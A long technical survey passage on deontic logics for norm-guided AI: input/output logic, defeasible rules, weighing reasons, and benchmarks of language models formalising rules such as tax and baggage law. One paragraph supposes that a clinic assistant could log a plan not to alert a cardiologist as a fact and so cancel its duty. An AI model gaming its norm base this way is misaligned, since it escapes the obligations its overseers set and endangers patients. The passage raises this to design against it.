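In Forrester's case, the norms are (⊤, ¬k) and (k, k ∧ g), where k stands for killing and g for doing it gently. Once the killing is a fact, constrained output drops the prohibition and returns k ∧ g. This is consistent, but k follows from k ∧ g, so weakening the output adds killing to the list of obligations. A logician can ignore this because the killing is already settled, but a program that looks for obligations to carry out might act on it. Writing the second norm as (k, g) avoids the problem.

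### What to do with a conflict

The simplest dilemma consists of two norms that require opposite things in the same situation:

G = {(a, b), (a, ¬b)}, A = {a}, C = ∅

With an empty constraint, the obligations only have to be consistent with each other. Either norm can be kept, but not both, so the maxfamily has two members and the outputs are Cn(b) and Cn(¬b). Sceptical output contains only tautologies, since b and ¬b have no other consequences in common. Credulous output contains both b and ¬b. Pigozzi and van der Torre connect this to a distinction in moral philosophy. Credulous output lists the obligations that apply at first sight, while sceptical output lists those that hold under every consistent reading of the norms.

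An agent cannot simply act on either output. If SWIFT's software used the sceptical output, it would find no duty concerning disclosure. Under a permissive default, it could then do whatever suited its other goals, with no sign that it was about to break a law. If it used the credulous output and blocked every action that violated an obligation, it would block both disclosing and not disclosing, even though it has to do one or the other. Comparing the two outputs would be better. An obligation that appears only in the credulous output shows that norms conflict, and the system can refer the matter to a person. Somebody has to decide beforehand what the system should do while it waits. A ranking of the norms can settle many conflicts without a referral.

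Sceptical output can still impose a duty when norms conflict. If the clinic has promised its last appointment to two patients, each promise creates a duty, and the constraint is that the clinic cannot keep both. Sceptical output then requires the clinic to see one of the two. Constrained output also preserves ordinary inferences where there is no conflict. In an example from the philosopher John Horty, Smith ought to fight in the army or perform alternative service, and he ought not to fight. It follows that he ought to perform alternative service. A logic that avoided contradictions by giving up the rule AND could not derive this conclusion.

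But sceptical output can also drop duties that seem unproblematic. *On the Complexity of Input/Output Logic* (Sun and Robaldo, 2017) discusses a dinner party with three norms. If Alice is invited, Bob must be too. If Bob is invited, Carol must be. If Carol is invited, Alice must not be. Alice has been invited. Under reusable output, the three norms together lead to a contradiction, and removing any one of them resolves it. Credulous output says to invite Bob and Carol. Sceptical output requires no further invitations, because one of the three maximal consistent sets of norms leaves out the norm about Bob. Yet inviting Bob alone would not require excluding Alice; the conflict arises only when the host also invites Carol.

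Constrained output can also mistake a violation for a dilemma. Li and colleagues change Chisholm's case so that the man ought to tell his neighbours he is coming whether or not he goes:

G = {(⊤, h), (⊤, t), (¬h, ¬t)}

Most people would still conclude that if he stays at home, he ought not to tell them. But once the duty to help is removed, the method gives the duty to tell and the duty not to tell equal priority, so sceptical output contains neither and credulous output contains both. The method has no way to represent that (¬h, ¬t) was written for exactly this violation.

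Their repair replaces the rule for strengthening the input. A duty x in situation a carries over to the more specific situation a ∧ b only if the norms do not forbid a ∧ b in situation a. The man ought to help, so staying at home is forbidden. The general duty to tell therefore does not carry over, and only the duty not to tell remains. By the same rule, every other unconditional duty lapses when he stays at home, even one unrelated to his neighbours. In the clinic example, a missed call to the cardiologist would suspend a general duty to protect patient data unless somebody had restated that duty for the case of a missed call, whereas constrained output would keep the duty in force.

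### How the wording of a norm changes the verdict

Makinson and van der Torre illustrate their doubts about constrained output with an example adapted from Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot. A holiday cottage must not have a fence or a dog, but an owner who keeps a dog anyway has to put up a fence as well as a warning sign:

G = {(⊤, ¬(f ∨ d)), (d, f ∧ w)}, A = C = {d}

Without the constraint, simple-minded output requires the owner both to have a fence and not to have one. The constraint removes the ban on fences and dogs because the owner already has a dog, so the remaining obligation is that the owner ought to put up a fence and a sign.

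Suppose the drafter had instead written the ban as two norms, (⊤, ¬f) and (⊤, ¬d). The ban means the same in ordinary language, since "no fence or dog" means no fence and no dog. But only the ban on dogs now contradicts the facts. The ban on fences remains and conflicts with the requirement to have one, so the maxfamily has two members, {(⊤, ¬f)} and {(d, f ∧ w)}. Under credulous output, the owner must both have no fence and have a fence with a sign. Sceptical output requires only that if there is a fence, there is also a sign, so an owner with a dog but no fence or sign would comply fully.

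Keeping the ban as a single norm can be just as bad. If it is the only norm in the code, the presence of a dog removes it, and the owner may then build a fence as well. The same would happen if the clinic's norm base told the assistant, in a single norm, not to disclose a patient's name or address. Once the assistant has disclosed the name, the norm contradicts the facts and drops out, and nothing in the output forbids disclosing the address. Writing the prohibition as two norms prevents this.

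Makinson and van der Torre consider automating the split with a program that rewrites each requirement as a conjunction and turns every part into a separate norm. This would fix the privacy norm, but it would also create the conflict in the original cottage case. They doubt that it would suit other examples of the same form or be enough for more complex ones, and remark that it "looks suspiciously like hacking". They leave open whether dependence on the wording is a virtue or a vice. It may be a virtue for a lawyer, since two separate prohibitions can express a different intention from a single combined one, but it is a risk for a system whose norms come from a policy written in ordinary English, because the policy's writers were not thinking about which prohibitions should survive the violation of others.

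Their remaining doubt is about the constraint itself. Suppose that a dog requires only a sign, (d, w), and no fence. The unconstrained output is then no fence, no dog and a sign, which is consistent in itself but contradicts the fact that there is a dog. The constraint rightly removes the duty not to have a dog if the dog is there for good, because the duty is then pointless. But if the owner could give the dog away, that duty is the one she most needs to know about, and with C = A she would learn only that she has to put up a sign.

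This matters more for AI systems than the dog example suggests, because an agent that is allowed to enter its own plans into C as facts can cancel any duty by planning to break it. The clinic's assistant could record that it will not alert the cardiologist, and its duty to send the alert would disappear. C should therefore contain only facts that the agent can no longer change, and the agent should not decide which facts qualify. The definitions allow this restriction, since C can differ from A, but they do not specify how to identify such facts.

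Even when the facts are settled, dropping a norm from the output removes the evidence that somebody broke it. Pigozzi and van der Torre call this the drowning problem. In the cottage case, an auditor who saw only the constrained output would find a duty to have a fence and a sign, but not the ban on dogs. The designer can solve this by recording which norms the constraint removed, or by also running the unconstrained operator and comparing its output with the facts.

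### Computational cost and the rio reasoner

Sun and Robaldo proved that checking a single formula without constraints is coNP-complete for out1, out2 and out4, and Ciabattoni and Rozplokhas later proved the same for out3. With constraints, the task moves to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, one level above NP and coNP. For all four operators, it is NP^NP-complete for credulous output and coNP^NP-complete for sceptical output.

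The superscript refers to an imaginary machine that can guess a solution and can also get the answer to any NP problem in a single step. To show that a formula is in the credulous output, the machine guesses a set of norms, then confirms that the set is maximal and that the formula follows from it. To show that a formula is not in the sceptical output, it guesses a maximal set from which the formula does not follow. These results compare the worst cases of different problems and do not predict how long reasoning with a particular norm base will take. Sun and Robaldo consider the complexity "not astonishingly high" and note that general modal logic is at least as hard.

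Steen added the constrained operators to *rio*, the reasoner that computes unconstrained output through satisfiability checks. He knows of no other program that automates constrained output. The user chooses sceptical or credulous output, lists the constraints and may rank the norms. On Chisholm's case, *rio* confirms that the man ought not to tell his neighbours he is coming.

To find the maximal sets, the program starts with the whole norm base and checks whether its output is consistent with the constraint. If it is not, the program tries every set with one norm fewer, and does the same for each set that fails. It must also discard any set contained in one it has already accepted. The procedure printed in the paper omits this step, and without it the sceptical output in Chisholm's case would be empty. In the worst case, the procedure checks all 2^n subsets of n norms, which is over a million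 for 20 norms. Steen presents the procedure mainly as an illustration and suggests using existing optimisation tools to find the sets more efficiently. Ten independent pairs of conflicting norms produce 1,024 maximal sets, though a program that checks a single formula does not have to list them all.

Steen's case study is a real legal conflict from May 2020, when Germany's Federal Constitutional Court refused to follow a European Court of Justice ruling on the European Central Bank's bond-buying programme because it considered the ruling methodologically unsound. Steen formalised the dispute with seven statements of fact and nine norms, including both courts' views of what counts as sound method. Unconstrained reusable output was contradictory. With constraints, *rio* found three maximal sets, one matching the European court's position and two matching the German court's. The sceptical output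 contained the procedural duties that both sides accepted and a conditional duty for the German court to follow the ruling if the ruling's method is sound. It did not settle whether the method was sound.

The credulous output was inconsistent. Steen reports it as everything that follows from a contradiction, which is what a program gets if it pools the outputs and then draws conclusions from the pool. A plain union would contain the opposing obligations without joining them. A designer who wants to use credulous output as a warning of conflicts would have to keep the outputs separate.

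*rio* produced a verdict on the ruling only when Steen ranked one court's view of method above the other's. The verdict was that the German court must follow the ruling if the European view ranked higher, and must not follow it if the German view did. The program thus located the disagreement precisely, but the user's ranking determined the answer. The study is small, and Steen leaves a broad evaluation to later work because there are few benchmarks and no competing systems. *rio* currently handles only propositional logic, so a hospital could not write one norm about all patients and would have to repeat it for each of them.

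## Exceptions, priorities and competing reasons

Few ethical norms hold without exception. People ought to keep their promises, but not if a child drowns as a result. Input/output logic applies the norm about promises even when a child is drowning, and constrained output cannot choose between two conflicting norms unless somebody has ranked them. Writing every exception into the norm's condition isn't practical, because nobody can list in advance everything that might excuse breaking a promise. Defeasible logics let people write the norm in its simple form and state the exceptions and priorities separately.

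### Defeasible deontic logic

In *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, Guido Governatori and colleagues developed a defeasible logic for obligations and permissions. A theory in this logic consists of facts, rules and a superiority relation, which ranks some rules above others. Strict rules have no exceptions. *Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences* (2012) gives the example that every cat is a mammal. Defeasible rules, such as "cats typically eat birds", hold unless something defeats them. Most norms are defeasible. For example, order ⇒O pay means that anyone who places an order ought normally to pay.

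A third type of rule, the defeater, can block a conclusion but cannot establish one. Suppose a traffic code forbids U-turns at traffic lights unless a sign permits them. If the drafter writes the exception as an obligation and ranks it above the prohibition, every driver who sees the sign has a duty to make a U-turn. A defeater removes the prohibition without creating that duty. A permissive rule, written ⇒P, has the same effect. Governatori and colleagues use one to represent Australian consumer credit law, which forbids people to engage in credit activities but permits licence holders to do so. The permission ranks above the prohibition. The superiority relation only matters between rules that, like these two, have contradictory conclusions.

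Unless an obligation is already among the given facts, a reasoner proves that q is obligatory in three steps:

1. It finds a rule that makes q obligatory and whose condition holds.
2. It collects every rule for ¬q, including permissions and defeaters.
3. It rebuts each of those rules, by showing either that the rule's condition fails or that a stronger rule for q applies.

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe these steps as an argument, the counter-arguments and the rebuttals.

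A proof can start from one rule and use another to rebut an objection. Suppose a clinic's assistant has two reasons to phone a patient, because a test result is urgent and the patient asked for a call. The reasons against phoning are that it is late in the evening and the patient's number is on a do-not-call list. If urgency outranks the late hour and the patient's request outranks the list, the assistant ought to call, even though neither reason for calling outranks both objections.

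When neither of two conflicting rules is stronger, the logic yields no obligation. For example, one rule might forbid vehicles from entering a park while another requires them to enter in an emergency. Without a ranking, an ambulance driver has no duty either to enter or to stay out, so both are permitted in the weak sense that no prohibition on either follows from the rules.

The logic also has a compact way to write contrary-to-duty norms. In the rule

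invoice ⇒O pay within 7 days ⊗ pay 5% interest ⊗ pay 10% interest

each duty after the first comes into force when the customer violates the one before it. A customer who ends up paying the 10% has complied with the contract, though less well than one who paid on time. With three separate rules, the same customer would have broken two of them.

All this can be computed in time proportional to the size of the theory, whereas constrained output may have to examine exponentially many sets of norms. But drafters have to use a simpler language in which every conclusion is a basic statement or its negation, so a rule cannot conclude that somebody ought to do at least one of two things.

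### Horty's theory of reasons

Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* (2007) starts from reasons and models them by adapting default logic, which the computer scientist Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980. A theory is a triple ⟨W, D, <⟩, where W is a set of facts, D is a set of defaults of the form X → Y, and < orders the defaults by strength. If X → Y is in D and X holds, then X is a reason for Y. In *The Logic of Reasons* (2014), Nair and Horty state the general principle that one should accept Y when X is established, unless something defeats the reason.

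To apply this principle, a reasoner looks for acceptable sets of defaults to act on. Relative to a set S, each default can have three properties:

- It is triggered if its premise follows from the facts and the conclusions of S.
- It is conflicted if its conclusion contradicts those facts and conclusions.
- It is defeated if a stronger triggered default supports something incompatible with its conclusion.

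S is acceptable if it contains exactly the defaults that are triggered but neither conflicted nor defeated. A further technical condition rules out circular support. An extension consists of the facts, the conclusions of an acceptable S and everything that follows from them. It describes one coherent way to respond to the reasons, and a theory may have several extensions.

### A promise and a drowning child

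Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for lunch, and on the way you see a child drowning. You cannot both save the child and get to lunch. In Horty's system, the theory is

W = {promise, drowning, ¬(lunch ∧ rescue)}

D = {δ1: promise → lunch, δ2: drowning → rescue}, with δ1 < δ2

Both defaults are triggered, but δ2 defeats δ1. The only acceptable set is {δ2}, so you ought to rescue the child and miss lunch.

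Defeasible deontic logic needs more rules for the same case. If the theory contained only promise ⇒O lunch and drowning ⇒O rescue, you would have both duties, because "lunch" and "rescue" do not formally contradict each other. The drafter has to add drowning ⇒O ¬lunch and promise ⇒O ¬rescue, and rank each drowning rule above the promise rule it conflicts with. You can then prove that you ought to rescue the child, because drowning ⇒O rescue outranks the only rule against it, promise ⇒O ¬rescue. A similar proof shows that you ought not to go to lunch.

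Although the promise loses, it is still a reason to go to lunch, because δ1 is still triggered in Horty's system. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, point out that this reason can help explain why you feel you should apologise to your friend even though you did the right thing. If your friend had released you from the promise, your reason would have lost all its force, which philosophers call undercutting, and you would have nothing to apologise for.

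If a drafter wants the system to apologise for missing lunch, the norm has to refer to the promise itself: promise, ¬lunch ⇒O apologise. The chain promise ⇒O lunch ⊗ apologise would not work, because its second duty comes into force only if you had a duty to go to lunch and violated it. You never had that duty, since the need to save the drowning child defeated it.

Now suppose you are also carrying medicine that a patient urgently needs, and you have time for only one of the three things. The ordering ranks the child above the lunch but doesn't include the medicine.

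In defeasible deontic logic, each of the three reasons now needs a rule for its own option and a rule against each of the other two, nine rules in all. The duty to rescue the child fails at the third step of the proof, because nothing outranks the new rule patient ⇒O ¬rescue. The duty to deliver the medicine fails in the same way. You still ought not to go to lunch, because the drowning rule against lunch outranks the promise. Since the logic requires neither the rescue nor the delivery, an agent that may do anything not forbidden could go home without helping either the child or the patient.

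Horty's theory has two extensions in this case, one in which you rescue the child and one in which you deliver the medicine. Neither includes lunch. Horty describes two ways to derive duties from several extensions, and these resemble sceptical and credulous output. If a duty has to hold in every extension, you ought to rescue the child or deliver the medicine, and going home is forbidden. If one extension is enough, you have a duty to do each, and you will violate one of them whatever you do.

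The duty to do one or the other is the most useful of these results for an agent that has to act. A designer can reproduce it in defeasible deontic logic by adding a term such as "emergency help", making emergency help obligatory in both emergencies, and specifying that the rescue and the delivery each count as emergency help. But this works only if the designer foresaw that the two emergencies might coincide.

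### Where the priorities come from

Both systems take the ordering as given. Legal systems have general principles for ordering norms: a higher authority's norm prevails over a lower one's, a later norm over an earlier one, and a specific norm over a general one. Ethics has no comparable set of accepted principles, and *The logic of reasons* (2018), the published version of Nair and Horty's chapter, lists the source of priorities among the topics that need more research.

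Some systems learn priorities from judgements about cases. Michael and Susan Anderson's GenEth derives a general principle from experts' judgements about the right action in a set of dilemmas. GRACE, which builds on Horty's theory, learns priorities from an overseer's corrections. With each correction, the overseer names the reason that should have prevailed. Jahn and colleagues chose this design because they doubt that anyone can write a complete and correct set of rules in advance for a system with many uses.

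A ranking of norms that is right in one case may be wrong in another. A promise to meet for lunch should give way to a colleague's urgent request for help, but a promise to drive a friend to dialysis probably should not. Governatori and colleagues give a legal example in which the law permits preferential hiring of both women and disabled people, but there is only one job. They rank the two permissions only for the facts of that case.

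In defeasible deontic logic, the drafter can write a separate rule for each kind of promise and rank each rule differently, but this makes the rule base longer. In Horty's 2007 paper, the system derives the ranking itself by default reasoning. It can use a default to infer that one default outranks another, for instance that a promise outranks a colleague's request if somebody's health depends on the promise. The ranking can then change with context, but when two defaults about ranking conflict, they need a ranking too. Moral particularists doubt that general principles can capture these changes at all.

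Another approach separates exceptions from priorities. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* ranks possible worlds separately by how normal and how good they are. A reasoner ignores abnormal worlds when determining whether an obligation holds. An unusual case therefore does not have to be ranked as a bad one, but someone has to supply both orderings.

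### Many weak reasons against a strong one

Suppose your promise to meet a friend for lunch outranks a colleague's request for an hour of help. If twenty colleagues each need you to stay, most people would say you should cancel lunch. Neither system gives this result, because the promise outranks each request taken singly and so defeats all twenty. The reasons for phoning the clinic's patient succeeded together only because each objection was weaker than one of those reasons.

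The drafter could add a rule for the case where twenty colleagues need help and rank it above the promise. This works if the requests are identical, because the drafter only has to set a threshold. With n different weak reasons, the drafter would have to decide which of up to 2^n combinations are strong enough to outweigh the promise. The 2018 chapter also lists the combined strength of reasons as an open problem.

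An alternative is to give each reason a numerical weight. *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, 2024) takes this approach, arguing that Horty's ordering has no natural way to add up the strengths of reasons. In the simplest version of the model, a reasoner adds up the weights of the reasons for each option and subtracts the weights of the reasons against it. The options with the highest total are permissible, and if there is only one, it is required. Other facts can change a reason's weight. Amplifiers raise it, attenuators lower it, and undercutters reduce it to zero.

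They illustrate the model with a slice of cake that you promised your mother you would eat. Your hungry niece is looking at it, but she stole a toy earlier today. They give eating the cake 2 points for the promise and 2 for your pleasure, a total of 4. Giving it away gets 3 points for the niece's hunger and 2 for her pleasure, minus 3 for rewarding a thief, a total of 2. So you should eat the cake. Then your mother releases you from the promise, which removes 2 points from eating it, and you learn that your niece regrets the theft, which reduces the penalty from 3 to 1. The totals are now 2 for eating the cake and 4 for giving it away, so you should give it away.

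People would find it hard to choose such weights directly, so Alcaraz and colleagues estimated them from cases with known verdicts. Their genetic algorithm starts with ten candidate sets of weights and scores each by the number of training cases it decides correctly. It keeps the better sets, recombines some of them, changes individual weights at random, and repeats this for 100 generations. They generated 500 cases with five options each, using 200 for training and 300 for testing. The learned weights gave the right verdict in roughly 90% of test cases with 50 considerations and in more than 80% with 100. With 50 considerations, accuracy was also above 90% when each training verdict had a 40% chance of being replaced by a random one.

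The cases behind these figures were random and synthetic, and the "correct" verdicts came from the model's own formulas with hidden weights. The experiment therefore shows that the algorithm can find weights that reproduce such verdicts, but not that the verdicts would match anybody's moral judgement. The algorithm was also given, from the start, which considerations counted for or against which options. With this information and the same weight for every consideration, the model already got 62% to 73% of cases right, depending on the formula. Much of its accuracy therefore came from being given what counts as a reason for what, and the researchers leave that judgement to experts. They also say that the framework is not ready for real use.

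Adding weights also allows many trivial reasons to outweigh a serious one, which a ranking prevents. If saving a child has a weight of 1,000 and keeping a lunch date has a weight of 1, then 1,001 lunch dates outweigh the child's life. Many people would reject that conclusion for any number of lunch dates. A designer could add weights within each class of reasons and rank the classes, but would then have to decide where one class ends and the next begins.

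Later work has mostly developed the theory. *A Principle-based Analysis for Numerical Balancing* (2024) compares the general properties of different ways to combine weights. Streit (2024), in *From Metaethics to Machine Decisions*, uses the weighing model for an agent that learns norms, and also studies reasons that justify an action without requiring it. Knoks and Slavkovik, who discuss rewards in reinforcement learning, are more sceptical about numbers. They argue that reasons come in different kinds, such as promises and harms, and that we should expect them to be more than numbers that can always be added up.

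*Balancing for Agent Decision Making through Argumentation* (Yu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) formalises a theory by the philosopher Chris Tucker that gives each reason two weights. A reason's justifying weight helps to make an action permissible, and its requiring weight helps to make the alternative impermissible. In Tucker's example, a child is trapped in a burning building, and you would suffer severe burns if you saved the child. Avoiding the burns has a justifying weight of 500 and a requiring weight of 0, while saving the child has 100 of each. You may stay out of the fire, because the justifying weight of avoiding the burns is greater than the requiring weight of saving the child. You may also go in, because avoiding the burns has no requiring weight. If each reason had only one weight, 500 for avoiding the burns and 100 for saving the child, the rescue would be impermissible.

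The model compares the options in pairs, and an option is permissible only if no other option beats it. Saving the child does not beat standing by, but going to the café does, because neither of those two options involves burns and the promise has a requiring weight of 25 with no reason opposing it. So you may save the child or keep your promise, but you may not stand by. Yu and colleagues take these weights as given. A system that had to learn them would have to learn two for each reason, and possibly different ones for each pair of options.

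## Connecting written norms and observed facts to formulas

Before a system can use any of the logics described so far, people have to translate each written norm into a formula, and the system has to describe its situation in the terms those formulas use. The reasoner checks neither step, so a mistake in either can lead to a wrong verdict even when the proof is valid.

### What a formaliser has to decide

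Suppose the clinic's handbook contains the sentence "Reception staff must not give out a patient's name and diagnosis." If n stands for giving out the name and d for giving out the diagnosis, there are two reasonable ways to write it:

(⊤, ¬(n ∧ d))

(⊤, ¬n ∧ ¬d)

The first formula forbids only giving out a name and a diagnosis together, which makes sense if the clinic wants to stop outsiders from linking a person to an illness. The second forbids giving out either one, which makes sense if the clinic wants to keep private who its patients are. If a caller asks who is in the waiting room and the receptionist gives a name but no diagnosis, she complies with the first formula and violates the second. Logic can't settle which formula is right, so somebody has to ask the clinic what it meant.

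The sentence also has unstated exceptions, since the receptionist can surely tell the patient's own surgeon. A defeasible logic lets the formaliser state such exceptions separately, but somebody still has to think of them. The formaliser also has to settle definitions, such as whether telling a pharmacist that a patient needs insulin gives out a diagnosis, and whether the rule still applies after the patient has died. As Wiles points out, lawmakers leave some terms vague on purpose, such as "reasonable" and "good faith". The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this vagueness open texture. A formaliser who gives such a term a fixed meaning changes the law while translating it.

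### Encoding the GDPR

*Formalizing GDPR provisions in reified I/O logic*, by Robaldo, Bartolini and colleagues, describes the DAPRECO knowledge base, the largest freely available encoding of law in input/output logic. It covers provisions of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. Laws often refer to features of an event, such as when it happened or whether it was voluntary, so the project used a reified version of the logic, which treats events and states as objects. If Alice voluntarily gives Bob a book, the giving is one object, and its being voluntary is a second object that refers to the first.

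The resulting formulas are long. In one of the project's examples, the rule that everyone who is blond or not wearing a tie ought to leave the room becomes a formula with eight variables: the person, the time, the tie, and separate objects for wearing the tie, not wearing it, being blond, the "or" and the leaving. Wiles, who implemented the core of this logic in the Wolfram programming language, says that no lawyer will ever write such a formula. His implementation doesn't yet handle violated or conflicting norms.

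According to Wiles, DAPRECO contains 271 obligations, 76 permissions and 619 constitutive rules, so almost two thirds of the encoding defines what counts as what rather than what people must or may do. The researchers linked the formulas to the parts of the regulation they represent, so a reader can compare the two. *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (2026) describes existing encodings of the GDPR as largely manual work by experts.

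Lawyers can interpret the same provision in incompatible ways, and the GDPR calls for further documents, such as codes of conduct, that adapt its rules to particular industries. Robaldo and colleagues therefore want the rules to be defeasible, so that a new official document can override an older one. They also say the knowledge base needs more work before it is ready for real applications.

### Testing a formalisation

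One way to find mistakes in a formalisation is to test it on cases. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019) developed LogiKEy for this purpose in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*. A LogiKEy project has three layers: a deontic logic, a set of norms written in that logic, and particular cases. Designers use the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to express all three in higher-order logic, which is powerful enough to define other logics. They then use theorem provers to try to prove that an expected verdict follows from the norms and facts, and model finders to look for a situation in which the norms and facts hold but the verdict does not.

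A designer might expect that, under the handbook sentence, giving out a name is always a violation. A model finder given the first formula would return a counterexample in which the receptionist gives out the name and keeps the diagnosis to herself. The clinic could then say whether it accepts this result. If it doesn't, the designer can change the norm or even the underlying logic, and rerun the cases.

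Benzmüller and colleagues applied the method to data protection rules that include contrary-to-duty norms, and to a moral theory by the philosopher Alan Gewirth. No program can settle every question in higher-order logic, but they report that this limitation often does not hinder experiments. The method can reveal a mistake only if someone thinks of a case that exposes it and knows the right answer.

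Wiles's experiments show how easily people miss such mistakes. In January 2024 he asked GPT-4 to translate four English rules into his implementation. Three of the four programs ran and looked right but encoded the wrong norm. One rule was that if a manager has to do something, his secretary must write it in his agenda. GPT-4 added a test in which Dave is not a manager and noted that no duty should therefore result, but the program returned one. Another rule required satellites to stay more than 200 kilometres from the International Space Station. GPT-4's program measured distance along the Earth's surface, so a satellite 400 kilometres directly above the station would have counted as zero kilometres away. Wiles accepted all three programs and noticed the errors only while preparing his 2026 paper.

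### How well language models formalise rules

Four sentences and one old model give little evidence of how often such errors occur. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 tasks about American federal tax, airline baggage fees, state housing law and immigration appeals. In each task, a model receives the rules, the facts of a case and a question. It either answers directly or writes a program in Prolog, a logic programming language, that encodes the rules and facts and computes the answer. Some models saw one or two worked examples before writing their program.

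The main results come from 251 hard cases. To find them, the researchers had three leading models write two programs each for every task, and marked a task as potentially hard if any of the six programs failed. People then removed ambiguous cases. The scores are therefore much lower than they would be on typical cases, and the selection also puts program-writing at a disadvantage compared with answering directly. These are the percentages of correct answers for two of the models:

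| Model and task | Direct answer | Program, no examples | Program, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, tax owed | 33.5 | 44.4 | 15.2 |
| o3, baggage fees | 37.8 | 18.5 | 90.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, tax owed | 41.2 | 21.9 | 21.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, baggage fees | 6.2 | 5.7 | 85.8 |

The tax figures come from only 35 cases, so each could be off by about 15 points. Examples changed the baggage scores by far too much to be chance. They probably made such a difference because all baggage cases use much the same fee rules, so an example program already contains most of the translation, while tax cases draw on different parts of the statute. All the general-purpose models tested came out in 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

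As in Wiles's experiment, many of the wrong answers came from programs that ran normally. Dou and colleagues compared the models' programs with reference programs in cases where three OpenAI models had failed on every attempt. In housing law, over 90% of the errors came from applying the wrong rule. When models calculated tax after seeing examples, 31% of errors came from a wrong rule, 42% from wrong facts and 22% from wrong arithmetic. Models therefore make mistakes in translating both rules and facts. The reference programs can also be wrong, because the researchers kept a program if it ran and gave the right answer, and people checked only a sample. Each program handles a single case, so it can give the right answer even if its version of the rule would fail in the next case.

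Models can also improve without formalising anything. Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026), in *DAR*, put the statute in a file and let models search it with ordinary command-line tools. With the better of two such setups, GPT-5.2's accuracy on the hard tax calculations rose from 30% to 60%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 36% to 54%, but that of the smaller open model Qwen3.5-35B fell from 34% to 11%. GPT-5.2 ran with its extended reasoning switched off, so it could probably score higher than 60%.

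### Translating a rulebook once

DeonticBench requires a new program for every case, but a company could translate its rulebook once, check the result and keep using it. Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026), in *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, tested this approach. Claude Opus 4.7 turned each rulebook into an answer set program and produced a form listing the facts that the program needs. For each question, a smaller model filled in the form without seeing the rulebook, and a solver computed the verdict. The researchers compared this with giving the same smaller models the whole rulebook as a prompt. The table shows the range of accuracy across four models:

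| Task | Rulebook in the prompt | Rulebook as logic |
|---|---|---|
| Baggage fees | 1–38% | 61–100% |
| Income tax | 0–10% | 31% |
| Basketball salary rules | 12–39% | 36–50% |
| Workplace conduct | 95–96% | 93–97% |

The logical version was also more stable. When the researchers reworded the tax questions, for instance by adding distractions or a frustrated tone, accuracy with the rulebook in the prompt fell to zero for all four models, while the logical version still got 24% to 29% right. It also used about 1,200 tokens per baggage question instead of about 11,700.

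The comparison is less favourable to logic than it looks, because a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, wrote the logical version. The researchers did not test how well that model would have done with the rulebook as a prompt. They also report that having a model write a program for each baggage question scores at most about 40%. That figure includes DeonticBench's results without examples, but o3 scored 91% on the same hard cases when it was given examples.

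On income tax, all four models scored exactly 31% with the logical version, although they differ a lot in ability. This suggests that the shared program limited the scores, not the models' reading of the questions. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic translation is not guaranteed to cover a whole policy, and that some of their programs have known gaps. A gap in the shared program affects every question that depends on it, but a person needs to fix it only once.

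The baggage rules were ambiguous in much the same way as the clinic's handbook. They did not specify which of a passenger's bags travels free, and the fee can depend on it. For 94 of the 300 questions, the solver found two or three permissible answers. The researchers added an instruction to choose the cheapest, which is a reasonable reading but is not in the airline's text. An airline that used the program would be bound by their decision in almost a third of these cases.

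Using logic made no real difference in applying workplace conduct rules. A typical rule forbids employees to work under the influence of drugs or alcohol. Once a model has determined whether someone in a story did so, the solver has nothing left to infer.

### From observations to the norm's terms

In reinforcement learning, designers usually connect states to norms with a labelling function L. For each state s, L(s) is the set of basic statements that are true in s, such as {evening, patient in danger}. L can be exact in a simulated world because the simulator tracks the full state. A clinic's AI assistant has to work from messages, so its labelling function will be a classifier or a language model, which will make mistakes.

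Suppose the assistant receives 10,000 messages, 50 of which report an emergency. Its classifier recognises 96% of emergencies and wrongly flags 2% of the other messages, so it finds 48 emergencies, misses two and raises 199 false alarms. The reasoner then derives a duty to call for help in 247 cases, about four fifths of which are not emergencies. In the two missed cases, it derives no duty to help a patient who is in danger. All of these derivations are valid. The errors come from the classifier, so a better logic or a faster reasoner would not reduce them.

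A constitutive norm then turns labels such as "location sent" and "recipient outside the clinic" into the term that the prohibition uses:

(location sent ∧ outside recipient ∧ no consent, disclosure)

Keeping such definitions separate from the prohibition makes errors easier to find. If the assistant wrongly sends a location, an auditor can check whether it misidentified the recipient or whether the clinic defined disclosure badly. The separation also makes the norms easier to change, because designers who build a definition into every rule have to edit every rule when the definition changes. When Wiles asked GPT-4 to formalise the rule that every man is obliged to run, it built the definition into the rule by writing a program that declared anyone it was applied to to be a man.

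Actions are harder to label than states. When the assistant sends a text to a phone number, the action may be a reminder if the number belongs to the patient and a disclosure if it belongs to a stranger. The labelling function must therefore take both the state and the action as inputs. A single action can also belong to several types. Sending a location to an ambulance service is both a disclosure and a way of getting help, so one norm may forbid it while another requires it.

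A norm may also describe an action so broadly that very different behaviours satisfy it. Wiles wrote a contract under which an imaginary robot guard dog has to "stop" anyone who comes within 100 metres of the house at night. His program correctly derives this duty but does not determine whether the dog should warn the person, block the way or tackle them. Other descriptions, such as "causing harm", depend on what happens after the action, so the system has to predict the outcome or use a substitute that it can check in advance. For example, "do not exceed the maximum dose" is easy to check, but it does not prevent harm to a patient who is allergic to the drug.

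### When the system is unsure

Treating every label as simply true or false discards the system's uncertainty about it. Input/output logic can use the information that a patient has one of two symptoms, but it cannot represent how likely each one is or what the system believes.

In *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026) let norms depend on beliefs. ("Doxastic" means "concerning belief".) They write Bc for "the agent believes c" and B̂c for "the agent considers c possible", meaning it does not believe ¬c. Suppose c means that there is a cyclist to the right of a self-driving car. A norm that forbids moving right if Bc holds allows the car to move right when it is unsure whether a cyclist is there. A norm that forbids moving right if B̂c holds requires the car to rule out a cyclist first. Either prohibition can apply without the car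 knowing, because the car may not believe that the norm exists.

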